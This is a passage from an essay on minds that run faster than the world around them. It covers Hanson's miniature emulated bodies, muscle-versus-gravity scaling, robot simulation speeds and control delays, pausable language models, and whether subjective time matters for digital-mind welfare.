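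At k = 1,000 she couldn't usefully take part, because a six-hour hearing would last about 250 subjective days. To keep working as a judge, she would need lawyers, jurors and clerks who ran at her speed, so one trial would require dozens of emulated people. Their law would also have to change at their speed, because a legislature that met once a year would meet once every thousand years of her time. An accelerated mind may therefore need a whole accelerated society, while an emulation at ordinary speed could join ours.

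Some institutions could not move into the matched world even then. Kugele and colleagues describe the Hubble Space Telescope as a joint achievement of scientists, committees and a satellite. Emulated astronomers could hold the committee meetings in seconds of clock time, but light from a distant galaxy would reach the satellite no faster. A one-hour exposure would take weeks of subjective time. A simulated telescope would show only the stars already in the program.

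## Could a smaller, faster body do the same job?

Engineers could avoid the argument over whether a virtual cup is good enough by giving the fast mind a real body that moves as quickly as the mind thinks. A mouse's legs go back and forth far faster than an elephant's, so the obvious way to speed up a body is to shrink it.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of emulated workers, whom he calls ems. In his summary of the chapter on scales, he writes that the natural physical body for a faster em to control is "proportionally smaller". His example is the kilo-em, an em at k = 1,000, whose body would be a millimetre tall. Gravity would seem weaker to it and winds would seem stronger.

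Robin Hanson expects most ems to live and work in virtual reality, so few would need small, fast bodies. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that ems who assemble or clean things would have robotic bodies sized and shaped for the job.

The idea goes back to an internet newsgroup post, *Lillipution Uploads*, in which Hanson (1992) suggested that uploading repels people partly because it is usually described as life in virtual realities with little connection to the physical world. Tiny bodies would let uploads think faster and still handle real objects. In *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, Hanson (1998) gave a different main reason for tiny bodies, which was that there would be a lot of physical work to supervise. He added that it is easy to underestimate how much it takes to simulate a vivid, natural-looking shared world, and that people would be uncomfortable knowing it wasn't real.

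### Checking Hanson's numbers

In the 1992 post, Hanson scales down a six-foot person, keeping the materials similar, and assumes that the time each movement takes shrinks in proportion to height. He then calculates how small the head can get and still hold a computer that runs the brain. He fills half of the skull with memory and half with processors, using the engineer Eric Drexler's estimates for computers with molecule-sized moving parts.

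If the brain model needs 10¹⁵ bits of memory and 10¹⁵ instructions a second, Hanson gets a body 6.8 mm tall that moves 266 times faster than ours. The arithmetic is right. At that scale, a skull's capacity shrinks from 1,500 cubic centimetres to about 0.077 cubic millimetres. At Drexler's 40 cubic nanometres per bit, half of that volume stores just under 10¹⁵ bits. Processors in the other half could run the mind at about k = 640, more than the body could use.

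They would also produce 56 watts of heat, which Hanson thought was "a bit much". Two years later, in *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) matched the mind's speed to the body's and gave rounder figures: a height of 7 mm, a speed 260 times ours and 16 watts of heat. (His earlier formulas give about 10 watts.) He joked that such people would glow like Tinkerbell unless they lived underwater. This is close to literally true, because a 7 mm person has about 26 square millimetres of skin, which would have to reach roughly 1,500°C to get rid of 16 watts by radiation alone.

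The kilo-em is harder to build. Height in these formulas grows with the cube root of the memory the brain needs, so a body 1.7 mm tall, a quarter of the larger body's height, has room for only a sixty-fourth of the memory. The lowest definite estimate that Hanson cites for the brain, a tenth of his 10¹⁵ bits, is still about six times more than would fit. Hanson's *Age of Em Criticism* reports that the physicist Richard Jones has long criticised Drexler for applying mechanical engineering to tiny chemical systems, so Jones would doubt even the larger body.

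The 1994 article suggests a way around this, in which the brain stays in one place and operates a tiny body by remote control. At k = 1,000, a brain 15 km away would add a tenth of a subjective second to each round of feedback, which is about the smallest delay that bothered people in the self-touch experiments. Hanson gives the same distance as the limit for kilo-ems who want to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

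### The muscle rule and the gravity rule

Hanson's assumption that movement times shrink in proportion to height is right for some movements and wrong for others. Something that starts from rest and accelerates steadily at a rate a covers a distance d in a time

t = √(2d / a)

Now make the body n times smaller, so that every distance becomes d/n. What happens to the acceleration depends on what does the pushing.

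Suppose it is a muscle. In lecture notes on animals that differ only in size, Kenneth Ho assumes that areas go with the square of length and volumes with the cube, which he calls not exactly true but reasonable. A muscle's strength depends on its cross-section, an area, while the weight of the limb it moves depends on volume. The force therefore falls by n² and the mass by n³, so the acceleration rises by n:

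t = √(2(d/n) / (na)) = (1/n) × √(2d / a)

A body n times smaller completes the same movement in 1/n of the time, because its hand moves at the same speed over a shorter distance. Hanson says a body must be k times smaller to keep up with a mind that runs k times faster.

Gravity gives everything the same acceleration g, whatever its size:

t = √(2(d/n) / g) = (1/√n) × √(2d / g)

Making a body n times smaller shortens the time it takes to fall by a factor of only √n, so for its falls to keep up with a mind running k times faster, the body must be k² times smaller. The same rule applies to pendulums, since a pendulum of length L takes 2π√(L/g) to swing back and forth. It also applies roughly to walking, because the leg swings a little like a pendulum.

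For a body that starts at 1.7 m, the two rules give very different sizes:

| Speed-up factor | Height that matches muscle movements | Height that matches falls and swings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 cm | 17 mm |
| 100 | 17 mm | 0.17 mm |
| 1,000 | 1.7 mm | 1.7 micrometres |

No single body height matches both the muscle rule and gravity unless k = 1. In a body that follows the muscle rule, the mind experiences gravity as k times weaker, so at k = 1,000 it seems a thousandth as strong as it does to us. For comparison, the Moon's gravity is a sixth of Earth's. If a kilo-em knocked a tiny cup off a table 0.8 mm high, the cup would take about 13 subjective seconds to land. That is much shorter than the seven subjective minutes a cup would take to fall from an ordinary table, but 32 times as long as that fall seems to us.

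A body that follows the gravity rule at k = 1,000 would be the size of a bacterium. By Hanson's figures, its skull could hold fewer than 40,000 bits, so its brain would have to be somewhere else. Gravity wouldn't work as planned either, except in a vacuum. A cup for this body would be about a tenth of a micrometre tall, and collisions with air molecules would move it much further than it fell.

Walking in real machines seems to follow the gravity rule. Carnegie Mellon engineers built a two-legged robot called Zippy that, according to the university, stands less than an inch and a half tall and walks at more than half a mile an hour, or about 0.22 metres a second. Zippy is roughly 45 times shorter than a person. Under the muscle rule, it should walk as fast as we do, about 1.4 metres a second. Under the gravity rule, distance shrinks 45 times and time shrinks √45 times, so it should walk at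 about 0.21 metres a second. Zippy's stride would therefore suit a mind at about k = 7, not k = 45.

A penny-sized running robot gives a similar result. Ackerman reports in *HAMR-Jr Is a Speedy Quadrupedal Robot the Size of a Penny* that it covers nearly 14 body lengths a second, which is only 30 centimetres. Scaled up to human size by the gravity rule, that speed is equivalent to a jog. Two robots can't settle the question, since motors and batteries also limit their speed, but neither comes close to human speed in metres per second.

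Spinning the room would satisfy both rules at once. Engineers already test small models of dams and embankments in centrifuges, because a model at one hundredth scale behaves much more like the real thing at 100 times normal gravity. A kilo-em in a body 1.7 mm tall would need 1,000 times normal gravity, which a 10 cm arm provides at about 3,000 turns a minute. To the kilo-em, the room would turn once every 20 seconds, and a dropped cup would take 0.4 seconds to fall.

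### What a tiny body gets back

Suppose a mind at k = 1,000 operates a body 1.7 mm tall in an ordinary room, with no centrifuge. Its arms can now keep up with the mind. Turning its head once again takes half a subjective second, and squeezing a crumb of sponge takes about one. Its reaches also stay steady, because delays in the body shrink by a factor of 1,000 too. A skill that depended on the lag between brain and body, like the sweeping of Beer's simulated agent, has a good chance of surviving.

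Speech would also work between kilo-ems. A voice box a thousand times smaller vibrates a thousand times faster, so one kilo-em's voice would have a normal pitch to another. But an ordinary person's voice, at 200 vibrations a second, would reach a kilo-em as one vibration every five subjective seconds, too slow to hear as sound.

Sight suffers most, because light blurs more when it passes through a smaller opening. A pupil 3 mm wide can separate points less than a sixtieth of a degree apart. For a pupil 3 micrometres wide, the limit is about 13 degrees, which is wider than a fist at arm's length. A kilo-em with miniature versions of our eyes could see that someone was in front of it but not who. Its eyes would also collect a billion times less light in each subjective second, so full sunlight would look about as dim as starlight. Hanson says only that visual resolution "might decline". His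 7 mm people would see better, but they still couldn't separate points less than about three degrees apart.

Engineers could put large cameras around the room and send the pictures to the brain. But then turning the head would change the picture only if a computer adjusted it, so this part of the coupling would again be partly virtual.

Other things would behave in new ways, not just at the wrong speed. The force of wind depends on a body's area, so it would be a thousand times stronger relative to the body's weight, and a light breeze could carry a kilo-em away. A raindrop 2 mm across would be bigger than the kilo-em. Water wouldn't pour from its cup, because surface tension would hold it in a bead. The person in this body spent years at human size learning how liquids move, and would have to learn again, much as the wearers of Kohler's lenses had to relearn where things were.

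### Which parts of the world need to keep up

To someone 1.7 mm tall with a proportionally faster mind, an ordinary room would seem enormous and events in it slow. Crossing four metres of floor would be like a 4 km walk, taking nearly a subjective hour even at our walking speed. A twenty-minute shower of rain would last two subjective weeks, and the time from one sunrise to the next would be 2.7 subjective years. In 1994, Hanson proposed an artificial sun that rises and sets about 260 times a day over tiny houses and trees. Living trees would be a problem, because they wouldn't grow 260 times faster to match.

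How well a tiny body restores the match therefore depends on what we compare. The table shows how many times too slow different events are for a mind at k = 1,000.

| Event | Ordinary body | Body 1.7 mm tall | Body 1.7 micrometres tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm by muscle | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 (far too fast) |
| A cup of the body's own scale falling | 1,000 | 32 | 1, in a vacuum |
| Ordinary people, ordinary cups, the weather | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

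Matching a body to a faster mind is easier when the speedup is small. At k = 4, a body 42 cm tall would move its arms at the right pace for the mind, and objects would seem to fall at only half the normal speed. The body could easily pick up an ordinary cup, but ordinary people would still seem to talk at a quarter of normal speed.

Ordinary people also live in a world that only partly matches the speed of their minds. Trees grow, glaciers move and stars cross the sky too slowly for us to see, and nobody thinks our experience is poorer for that. For sensorimotor theorists, the body and whatever it can touch, turn or walk around are the important things to match. A tiny body restores most of this except sight, and the cup in its hand is real. That should satisfy anyone who rejected the virtual room because nothing in it was physical. It also meets Thompson and Cosmelli's demand that a substitute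 body be real and synthetic, not virtual.

Life-based enactivists would ask how the body keeps itself going. Hanson's 7 mm person weighs about 4 milligrams and uses about 5,300 joules in one subjective day, so it would have to eat about 36 times its own weight in fat over that day to get the energy from food. Like an emulation in a virtual room, it would need a power supply that someone else maintains.

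A mind in a small, fast body would also need fast company, as it would in a virtual world. Hanson suggests shrinking everybody, and calculates that billions of tiny people could live in one high-rise building with enough power and cooling.

### What small animals show

A small body can act quickly in ordinary air and gravity. A fruit fly is under 3 mm long and beats its wings about 200 times a second, while a person can flap their arms perhaps two or three times. Flies also cope well even though the weather and most large animals are slow compared with their own movements, so a creature can perceive and act when only its immediate surroundings keep pace with it.

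But a fly differs from a person in more than size and speed. It has about 140,000 neurons to our 86 billion, and its eyes, feet and wings evolved for a world where gravity matters little and air matters a lot. A human emulation would bring habits learned in a body 600 times longer.

A signal takes about as long to cross a synapse, the gap between two neurons, in a shrew as in an elephant, so small animals' brains aren't sped up to match their bodies. A shrew's movements are so brief that this delay takes up a much larger share of each one, leaving the shrew less time to respond when it stumbles. Small animals probably cope partly through springy muscles and legs, which resist a disturbance before any nerve signal arrives. An emulation in a tiny body wouldn't have this problem, because its synapses would speed up with the rest of its brain. It would have as much time to think during a stumble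 as we do, or far more, since gravity would seem so weak to it that falling over would feel like it took half a minute.

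## What do robots and other embodied AI systems show about matching speeds?

Nobody has an emulation to put in a tiny body, but engineers already train robots at one speed and run them at another. They train a policy, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands, in a physics simulator and then copy it onto a real machine. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports training a walking policy in that time on one graphics card. Thousands of simulated humanoids tried out movements at once, and the training program adjusted the policy towards movements that scored well on criteria such as keeping to a commanded speed, staying upright and not crossing the feet. The humanoids walked on rough ground, and the simulator pushed them every few seconds.

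Seo and colleagues then ran their policies on two models of real humanoid robot. A policy they had trained separately to copy human movements got a real robot through a dance more than two minutes long. So a skill at handling a body and a floor can transfer from a simulator to a real room. Whether it also transferred to a different speed depends on how fast the simulated robots were running, and the headline figures are misleading about that.

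### How fast a simulated robot runs

A policy in a simulator looks like a fast mind in a matched world, because the same program simulates the body, the floor and gravity. *MorFiC* (2026), which trains four-legged robots, reports 400 million steps in roughly two hours. At the simulator's 0.005 seconds per step, that is 23 days of simulated walking, which suggests a k of about 280.

But 4,096 robots shared those steps, so each got about eight simulated minutes in two hours of clock time. Each robot ran about fifteen times slower than a real one. (Even if each counted step covered four of the simulator's steps, which is a common way of counting, each robot would have run at about a quarter of real speed.)

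Reported simulator speeds usually don't show this. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a simulator for training robots, defines speed as the total number of steps taken by all the robots divided by the time spent on simulating and learning. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, collects such figures for robot hands and notes that Isaac Lab's paper never says how much simulated time a step covers. By contrast, *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for humanoids, gives the speed of a single simulated world. The last column here is each total divided by the number of robots.

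| System | Robots at once | Steps per clock second, all robots | Steps per clock second, each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGym 2.0, no cameras | 1 | 360 to 550 | 360 to 550 |
| BiGym 2.0, three small cameras | 1 | 210 to 278 | 210 to 278 |
| MorFiC | 4,096 | about 56,000 | about 14 |
| Isaac Lab, robot hand | 16,384 | over 900,000 | about 55 |
| Isaac Gym (an earlier simulator), robot hand | 16,384 | 150,000 | about 9 |

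In BiGym 2.0, the robot acts 50 times per simulated second, so the simulation runs 7 to 11 times faster than real time without cameras and 4 to 6 times faster with them. These figures measure how much the controller, body and room speed up together. If the robot hands took 60 steps per simulated second, they would run at about real time in Isaac Lab and about a sixth of that speed in Isaac Gym.

None of this affects the policy, because its readings, like the steps of an emulation, contain no information about how long the computer took to produce them. The rescaling result therefore holds in practice, at least for skill, whether the simulated robot ran faster or slower than the real one.

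Robots provide much less evidence about a fast mind in a slow world, because engineers deliberately keep the ratio of decisions to events the same as in training. The humanoid in *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) needs 3.2 milliseconds to compute a command but issues one only every 20 milliseconds, so its policy is idle 84% of the time. If it made decisions as fast as its computer allows, about six times as often, its legs would move only a sixth as far between decisions as they did in training. It might well perform badly, as Beer's agent did when its neurons sped up.

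### Adding lag on purpose

In most simulators the world stands still while the policy computes, but the real world keeps moving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the sources of delay in a real humanoid: sensing, estimating its own state, running the policy, sending the command and moving the motors. A policy trained without these delays would face all of them from its first step on a real robot.

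Engineers deal with this by adding lag to the simulator and varying it at random, so that the policy can't rely on one value. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which trains robot hands from a single human demonstration, delays both sensor readings and the execution of commands by up to 50 milliseconds each. *SwingBot* (2026) trains a humanoid to swing from its arms, and delays its commands by up to five steps and its readings by up to three. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) delays commands by five to ten steps, so its policies never train without lag. *Push the Limit* (2026) gives a sprinting humanoid simulated motors that respond late, and its policy then ran on the physical robot without further training.

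The longest delays are in remote control. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), a robot arm follows the movements of a second device whose signals arrive with a delay that varies between 90 and 290 milliseconds. One part of the system estimates the device's movements from the late signals, and another adds small corrections to an ordinary controller. The system was trained in simulation and then worked on a real arm without adjustment, though with larger errors.

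By the formula used earlier for people, a mind at about k = 2.5 would wait an extra 290 milliseconds. So robots, like the people in delay experiments, have been tested only at low values of k.

Modern policies might adjust to the delay they encounter, which Rohde and Di Paolo's simulated agents never did. The policy in Dex-One2Many has a memory of recent steps, so in principle it could estimate the delay in its readings. But it might instead move in a way that tolerates any delay in the range, and we couldn't tell which it does from a high success rate.

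### Several speeds in one machine

On a real robot, the policy is usually one of several loops that run at different rates. In *HybridMimic* (2026), a policy makes 50 decisions a second while a whole-body controller makes 500. *Physical AI* describes a robot with the same two rates, where the policy sets a target position for each joint and the motors' controllers repeatedly move the joints towards it. In the simulator where that policy trained, it also ran at 50 decisions a second, but the joint controllers made only 200 corrections a second. The humanoid in *PRIOR* (2026) gets 30 depth images a second and issues 50 commands, so some commands rely on the same image as the one before.

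Large models add a slower layer of control above a robot's faster controllers. The model in *ζ₀* (2026) moves its humanoid's legs through a separate whole-body controller. Each of the model's outputs contains 64 numbers that this controller uses to move the body, and 12 more for the hands.

If a slow model issued commands one at a time, the robot would freeze between them, so the model issues them in batches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each batch holds 25 commands, the robot carries out 50 commands a second, and the model needs 0.2 seconds to compute a batch. If the model starts computing the next batch only when the current one runs out, the robot moves for half a second and then stops for 0.2 seconds, rather like Ferrell's operators with their delayed arm. If the model starts 0.2 seconds earlier, the robot never stops.

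The price is a slower reaction. Suppose someone knocks a cup off the table just after the model has taken its picture of the scene. The next picture comes half a second later, and the first command based on it comes 0.2 seconds after that. In general,

longest time to react = length of a batch + time to compute one

which here is 0.7 seconds, and the cup lands after 0.4. The usual remedy goes by the name of receding-horizon execution, and ζ₀ uses it. The model plans a long batch, the robot carries out only the first part, and the model then plans again from a new picture. If the robot in the example used only ten commands from each batch, it would react within 0.4 seconds, just as the cup hit the floor.

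A robot like this has no single speed-up factor. Its joints respond to a push within milliseconds, while the model that chose the movement may not register the push until the next batch. People are a little like this too, since they pull a hand back from a hot pan before they feel the pain. Grabbiness, in O'Regan and Noë's sense, is hard to locate in a robot that works in batches, because one layer reacts to sudden events and another does the planning.

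A fast mind with an ordinary body could use the same arrangement in reverse. At k = 1,000 it would not need batches, since it could compute each command afresh. But it might want an ordinary-speed controller to run the arm, so that it could think about something else during the 200 subjective seconds of each round of feedback. It would then be coupled to the cup only through the controller that did the reaching, and a sensorimotor theorist would have to decide whether the skill belonged to the mind or to the controller.

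### When the world keeps going

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested and timed five systems that control the same kind of small robot arm. Each system worked through the same 45 arrangements of objects on a real robot. One system uses a robot policy called Galaxea 0.5 alone, and its median run took 37.5 seconds. Another pairs that policy with a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and its median run took 196.6 seconds. The other three systems had medians between 38 and 59 seconds.

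These times include the waits for the language model to respond. They measure how long each run lasted, whether or not it succeeded, so a system that fails early gets a short time. They show that the robot took about five times as long on the tasks with the language model, but not that it did them any worse.

That doesn't matter if the objects in the room stay where they are and the robot has no time limit. A two-minute limit would have cut off more than half of the runs with the language model, but at most 5% of those with the policy alone. The real-robot trials in ζ₀ do count a timeout as a failure. *Roboclock* (2026), a test of how well robots deal with time, gives each simulated task a time budget. Even a budget doesn't always penalise slow computing, because a model in a simulator can take an hour over a decision without using up any simulated time, unless the designers keep the world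 running while it computes.

The effect of delay is easy to estimate when a robot reaches for a moving object. An object rolling at half a metre a second travels 2.5 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay, which a robot hand can probably tolerate. During a 200-millisecond delay it travels 10 centimetres, and the hand may miss it. The robot can make up for some of this by predicting where the object will be, but it can't predict that someone will kick it.

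A fast mind would face the reverse of this mismatch. By the equations for a mismatched world, a mind that runs five times too slowly is in the same position as an ordinary mind whose surroundings run five times too fast, and it misses things altogether. A mind that runs too fast doesn't miss the ball, and it can always wait, as the humanoid's idle computer does. As far as skill goes, it seems much better to be too fast than too slow.

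But a conscious emulation would have to live through the wait in discomfort unless its engineers slowed or stopped the program, which means lowering k.

### Worlds that pause

Software agents often work in a world that waits for them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate computation for each. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that the machine could stop for any length of time between two turns of the conversation, between two tokens, or even partway through computing one, and the eventual text would be the same. He contrasts this with a cook boiling a pan, a child catching a ball and a mouse running from a cat. Their brains can't be paused partway through, and if the cook's could, the pan would boil over during the pause.

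During a pause, k is zero, so no subjective time passes however long the user is away. The coupling between the model and its surroundings stops and later resumes exactly where it was, whereas for a fast mind in an ordinary room it would stretch out in subjective time. The same is true of an agent that edits a file, runs a test and uses the result to decide on its next edit. The agent and the file influence each other, but the file doesn't change while the model computes. If the agent is also dealing with people or a live website, part of its world can change during that time.

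Shanahan is discussing simple chatbots of early 2024, without tools or images, and says their pauses separate them from living animals. The pauses wouldn't separate a chatbot from an emulation, though. Engineers could freeze an emulated cook together with her virtual kitchen and restart both a year later without changing whether the pan boils over. Shanahan's cook can't be paused because her kitchen would carry on without her, so whether she can be paused depends on the kitchen as much as on her brain.

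Each of a language model's computations takes in the whole conversation so far and is meant to predict what comes next, so in that sense both the recent past and the near future are present in it. For this reason, Shanahan resists the conclusion that any experience the model had would come in isolated flashes.

Shanahan thinks another difference matters more. An animal moves along continuous paths through a world of continuous surfaces, so each moment of its experience is much like the one before, and it notices changes against that stable background. A language model receives a string of tokens, none of which resembles the last. Shanahan compares human experience to a string of pearls that vary slightly, and the model's, if it had any, to a necklace of randomly assorted colours. He suggests that change as we know it would have no place in such experience. A fast mind in an ordinary room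 would have the opposite problem. At k = 1,000, its experience would be almost identical for minutes on end, so it would have a stable background but hardly any change to notice.

He offers this as part of a search for ways of talking about language models that ring true, not as a discovery about what they feel. He thinks it's a mistake to ask what it is really like to be one.

Learned world models fall between the paused conversation and the physics simulator. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will sense next, given what the agent does, and some can generate a scene that a user moves through. One of these, Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, produces 24 pictures a second and, according to the company, keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes. Such a world isn't tied to clock time, because the model produces the next picture when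 the next action arrives. It could therefore pause with the agent or, on faster hardware, speed up with it. At its present rate, Genie 3 would show a mind at k = 1,000 a new picture every 42 subjective seconds.

A learned model's weakness is keeping a scene consistent. A physics simulator stores the position of the jug, so the handle is still there when the agent walks round a second time. The learned model has to reconstruct the handle from what it has learned about jugs and its record of the scene so far. If the handle sometimes moves or disappears, the sensorimotor contingencies hold only while the scene stays consistent, however well the speeds match.

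### Is there anyone in the loop?

All of these systems have some kind of coupling, and the walking robots have a very good one. Whether that makes them agents is a separate question. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets three conditions for an agent, much like those that life-based enactivists set for a mind. An agent must make and maintain itself, its own needs must make some things good for it and others bad, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings accordingly, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar.

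They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions. A language model doesn't produce itself, and once training is over, its actions don't change it. Its goals come from the people who trained it. It also partly fails the third condition, because it acts only when prompted, though they grant that a model with tools and a memory, working from its own earlier output, gets closer to being the source of what it does. They compare a real conversation to a dance, in which each partner keeps adjusting to the other, and contrast this with planning moves in chess by mail. An exchange with a paused chatbot is closer to the chess, and in their view the user imagines much of the partner.

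They were writing about chatbots and thought it too early to judge robots. But the same conditions give a fairly clear answer for a policy like Seo and colleagues'. It has a body and acts without waiting for a prompt each time. However, its designers chose everything it was rewarded for, including staying upright, and when a simulated robot fell, the program restarted it. On a real robot, a fall damages the machine and ordinarily leaves the finished policy unchanged. None of the conditions involves speed, so the policy fails them both in the simulator and on a real robot.

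Barandiaran and Almendros allow that an agent can maintain itself through its habits as well as its metabolism, and an emulation would do better by that standard. Someone who reads every evening becomes more of a reader, which partly shapes what she wants. An emulated brain that kept learning would sustain its habits in this way, whether it ran at k = 1 or k = 1,000.

O'Regan (2012), in *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels*, argues that the abilities a robot still needs in order to feel are very hard to build but not logically impossible. Sensorimotor skill alone is not enough. In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, he points out that a thermostat and a missile guidance system also have sensorimotor contingencies, and surely they don't feel anything. To be conscious of a sponge's softness, a perceiver must also be making use of it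 in a wider context.

O'Regan's example is a robot that washes dishes. It detects that sponges are soft and plates are hard, so it wipes the plates with the sponge. He says we wouldn't call it conscious of the softness even if it printed that it was checking for softness, because its dishwashing routine could print that automatically. To count as conscious of it, the robot would have to show that it knew what else it could be attending to, such as the sound of the television, the tiredness in its limbs, or the thought that it might be nicer to be reading a book.

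A robot with a language model could now easily produce remarks like these. That makes O'Regan's test harder to apply, because a language model learns to write about tired limbs from people who have them. Such a remark would count as evidence only if it depended on the state of the robot's own limbs and the robot also used that information to decide what to do. A system like the one in SO-101 Bench has some of what is needed, since it connects a model that can discuss almost anything to a real arm and real cameras. Nobody has shown that the model and the hardware work together in the way O'Regan describes.

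Radical enactivists can't use the same reason for denying that walking robots feel. Hutto and Myin reject the requirement of cognitive access, and O'Regan objects that without it there is no obvious reason to deny that even a thermostat feels. A robot that walks well without representing anything seems to do much the same thing that Hutto and Myin say basic minds do. They could reply that the robot has no history of its own, because it received responses that thousands of simulated bodies had built up. But an emulation also receives its responses from another body, the one whose brain engineers scanned.

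In *How to Make a Robot that Feels* (Arrabales and O'Regan, 2010), O'Regan repeats that a perceiver needs only to know how her sensations would change if she moved. He compares this to feeling at home in the living room, which comes from knowing implicitly which way the kitchen is. A robot with a fast mind would still have that knowledge while waiting for its slow arm, so on this view its experience could continue between movements. A policy that is idle between commands runs no process that could use such knowledge, and neither does a language model between turns.

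Some researchers have built robots based on the sensorimotor theory. *The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* presents experiments with robots that use a computational model of sensorimotor contingencies, and claims only that they "invite us to think about consciousness" in artificial agents. That caution seems right. Engineers who train a robot to walk in a simulator show that they can transfer a skilled coupling from one speed to another. To show that an experience can also be transferred, they would first need a robot that has experiences.

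## How does the answer affect the welfare of a faster mind?

If an emulation has experiences that feel good or bad, its speed could matter a great deal to its welfare. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. Speed is one of several ways this could happen. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that humanlike digital minds could think thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than we do. They say that if such a mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, its gains from living longer should be measured in subjective time.

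Bostrom and Yudkowsky had earlier stated this principle in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*: when the duration of an experience matters morally, its subjective duration is what counts. They don't argue for the principle, but they show why we might need one. Suppose a court sentences an emulation at k = 1,000 to four years in prison. If the court means clock time, the emulation serves 4,000 subjective years. If it means subjective time, the sentence is over in about a day and a half. Or suppose a fast AI and a human are both in pain, and each second of delay adds about 17 subjective minutes to the AI's pain. We would have to decide whether to help the AI first.

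Both papers are about subjective time, not felt duration. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that a stimulant drug can make someone's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed, without much changing the speed of the brain's basic computations. Mogensen nevertheless reads Shulman and Bostrom as relying on felt duration, and he replies to that view. The difference matters in a matched world. Nothing feels slow there, so a clock hour can be worth more to a fast mind than to us only because the mind gets through 1,000 hours of life in it.

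### Why a pain that feels longer might not be worse

Mogensen takes theories of felt duration one at a time and asks whether what each describes could make a pain worse. If an event feels longer because more thoughts accompany it, as Phillips and Arstila hold, then a pain that feels longer is accompanied by faster thoughts. Mogensen can't see why that would make the pain worse. He grants that thinking can change how intense a pain is, for example when someone expects it to get worse, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense.

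On the theory that experience comes in discrete frames, a pain that feels longer has more frames. He can think of a way for this to matter. Perhaps each frame is a brief flash of pain lasting x milliseconds, followed by an unconscious gap of y milliseconds that we never notice. A faster frame rate could then fill the gaps with more flashes. But that can multiply the pain by at most

1 + y/x

If the flashes and gaps are equally long, a fast mind can suffer at most twice as much per clock hour as an ordinary one. For it to suffer a thousand times as much, ordinary people would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of their waking lives. The pain would be worse only because it filled more of each clock hour. In an emulation, the flashes would presumably shorten along with everything else, so the pain would fill no more of each hour than before.

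### Simone's life at different speeds

Many people believe in subjective time because of a thought experiment, which Mogensen sets out in detail. Tiny probes record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone, down to the molecules, from birth to death. Engineers use the recording to simulate her nervous system. One computer simulates her whole life in less than an hour, and another takes decades. If computers can have experiences, both runs should produce the same ones, and neither simulated Simone could tell how fast her simulation was running. It seems to follow that both runs contain the same amount of happiness and suffering, so clock time can't be the right measure of either.

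Mogensen doubts that the runs contain the same amount. The usual reason for thinking they do is that Simone couldn't tell them apart, but he asks what that means. We have to compare the runs moment by moment, so we must first decide which moments to pair. If we pair them by the clock, the runs are easy to tell apart, because an hour after the start one Simone is a newborn and another has died. If we pair them by subjective time, we have assumed what we wanted to prove.

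We could instead call two experiences indistinguishable if there is some way to pair their moments so that the subject couldn't tell the members of any pair apart. Mogensen shows that indistinguishable experiences, in this sense, can differ in value. Suppose one very simple mind feels a constant pain for a second and then ceases to exist, and another feels the same pain for two seconds. If we pair each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 2t of the longer one, every pair matches, so the pains are indistinguishable, yet the longer one is surely worse. Lee used a similar pairing to argue that an hour of pain has no built-in felt length.

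The example counts against that definition, but it is only a weak objection to subjective time. If the two simple minds run at the same speed, the longer pain involves twice as much processing, whereas Simone's runs all involve the same amount. Someone who measures experience by processing can therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse and still hold that Simone's lives are equally good.

The other reason for thinking the runs equal is that they carry out the same computation. The Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies a sequence of steps but not how long each step takes. If a mind is a computation of this kind, speed seems irrelevant to it. Mogensen replies that this is a well-known gap in the model. A model that leaves out time can't show that time doesn't matter, just as a musical score with no tempo markings doesn't show that a performance has no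 tempo.

A reader of Mogensen's working paper tried to make the argument without computers. The reader imagined two identical brains going through the same physical events, except that in one of them signals travel twice as fast and the intervals between firings are half as long. The reader thought that any plausible theory should assign both brains the same total pleasure or pain. Mogensen answered that his objection still applies, because a description that lists the events but leaves out how long they take is incomplete in the same way. He was claiming only that this is a bad reason for saying the brains have the same value, not that their value differs.

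*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft paper written partly in reply to Mogensen, argues that when all of a mind's functions slow down, its experience must slow down with them. Otherwise someone could have the experience of talking to you before the conversation took place. This is a good argument, but it leaves open whether a slower pain is a worse one. To answer that, the draft distinguishes two ideas of well-being. On the first, well-being is an amount of value that fills a stretch of time, so a longer stretch holds more. On the second, well-being matters only because it happens to somebody, and what counts is how much of it happens to how much of a subject.

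Measuring welfare by clock time also has an awkward consequence, because engineers could then make a happy emulated life contain a hundred times as much happiness by running the same program a hundred times slower. A commenter on Mogensen's summary of his argument, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, suggested a way to avoid this. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between rounds of signals without slowing the signals themselves, and a pause may count for no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, the slow Simone has the same experiences with longer blanks between them. Even someone who counts only the clock time that experience fills would then find the same total in every run, at least where engineers change the speed this way.

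### What Simone's case assumes

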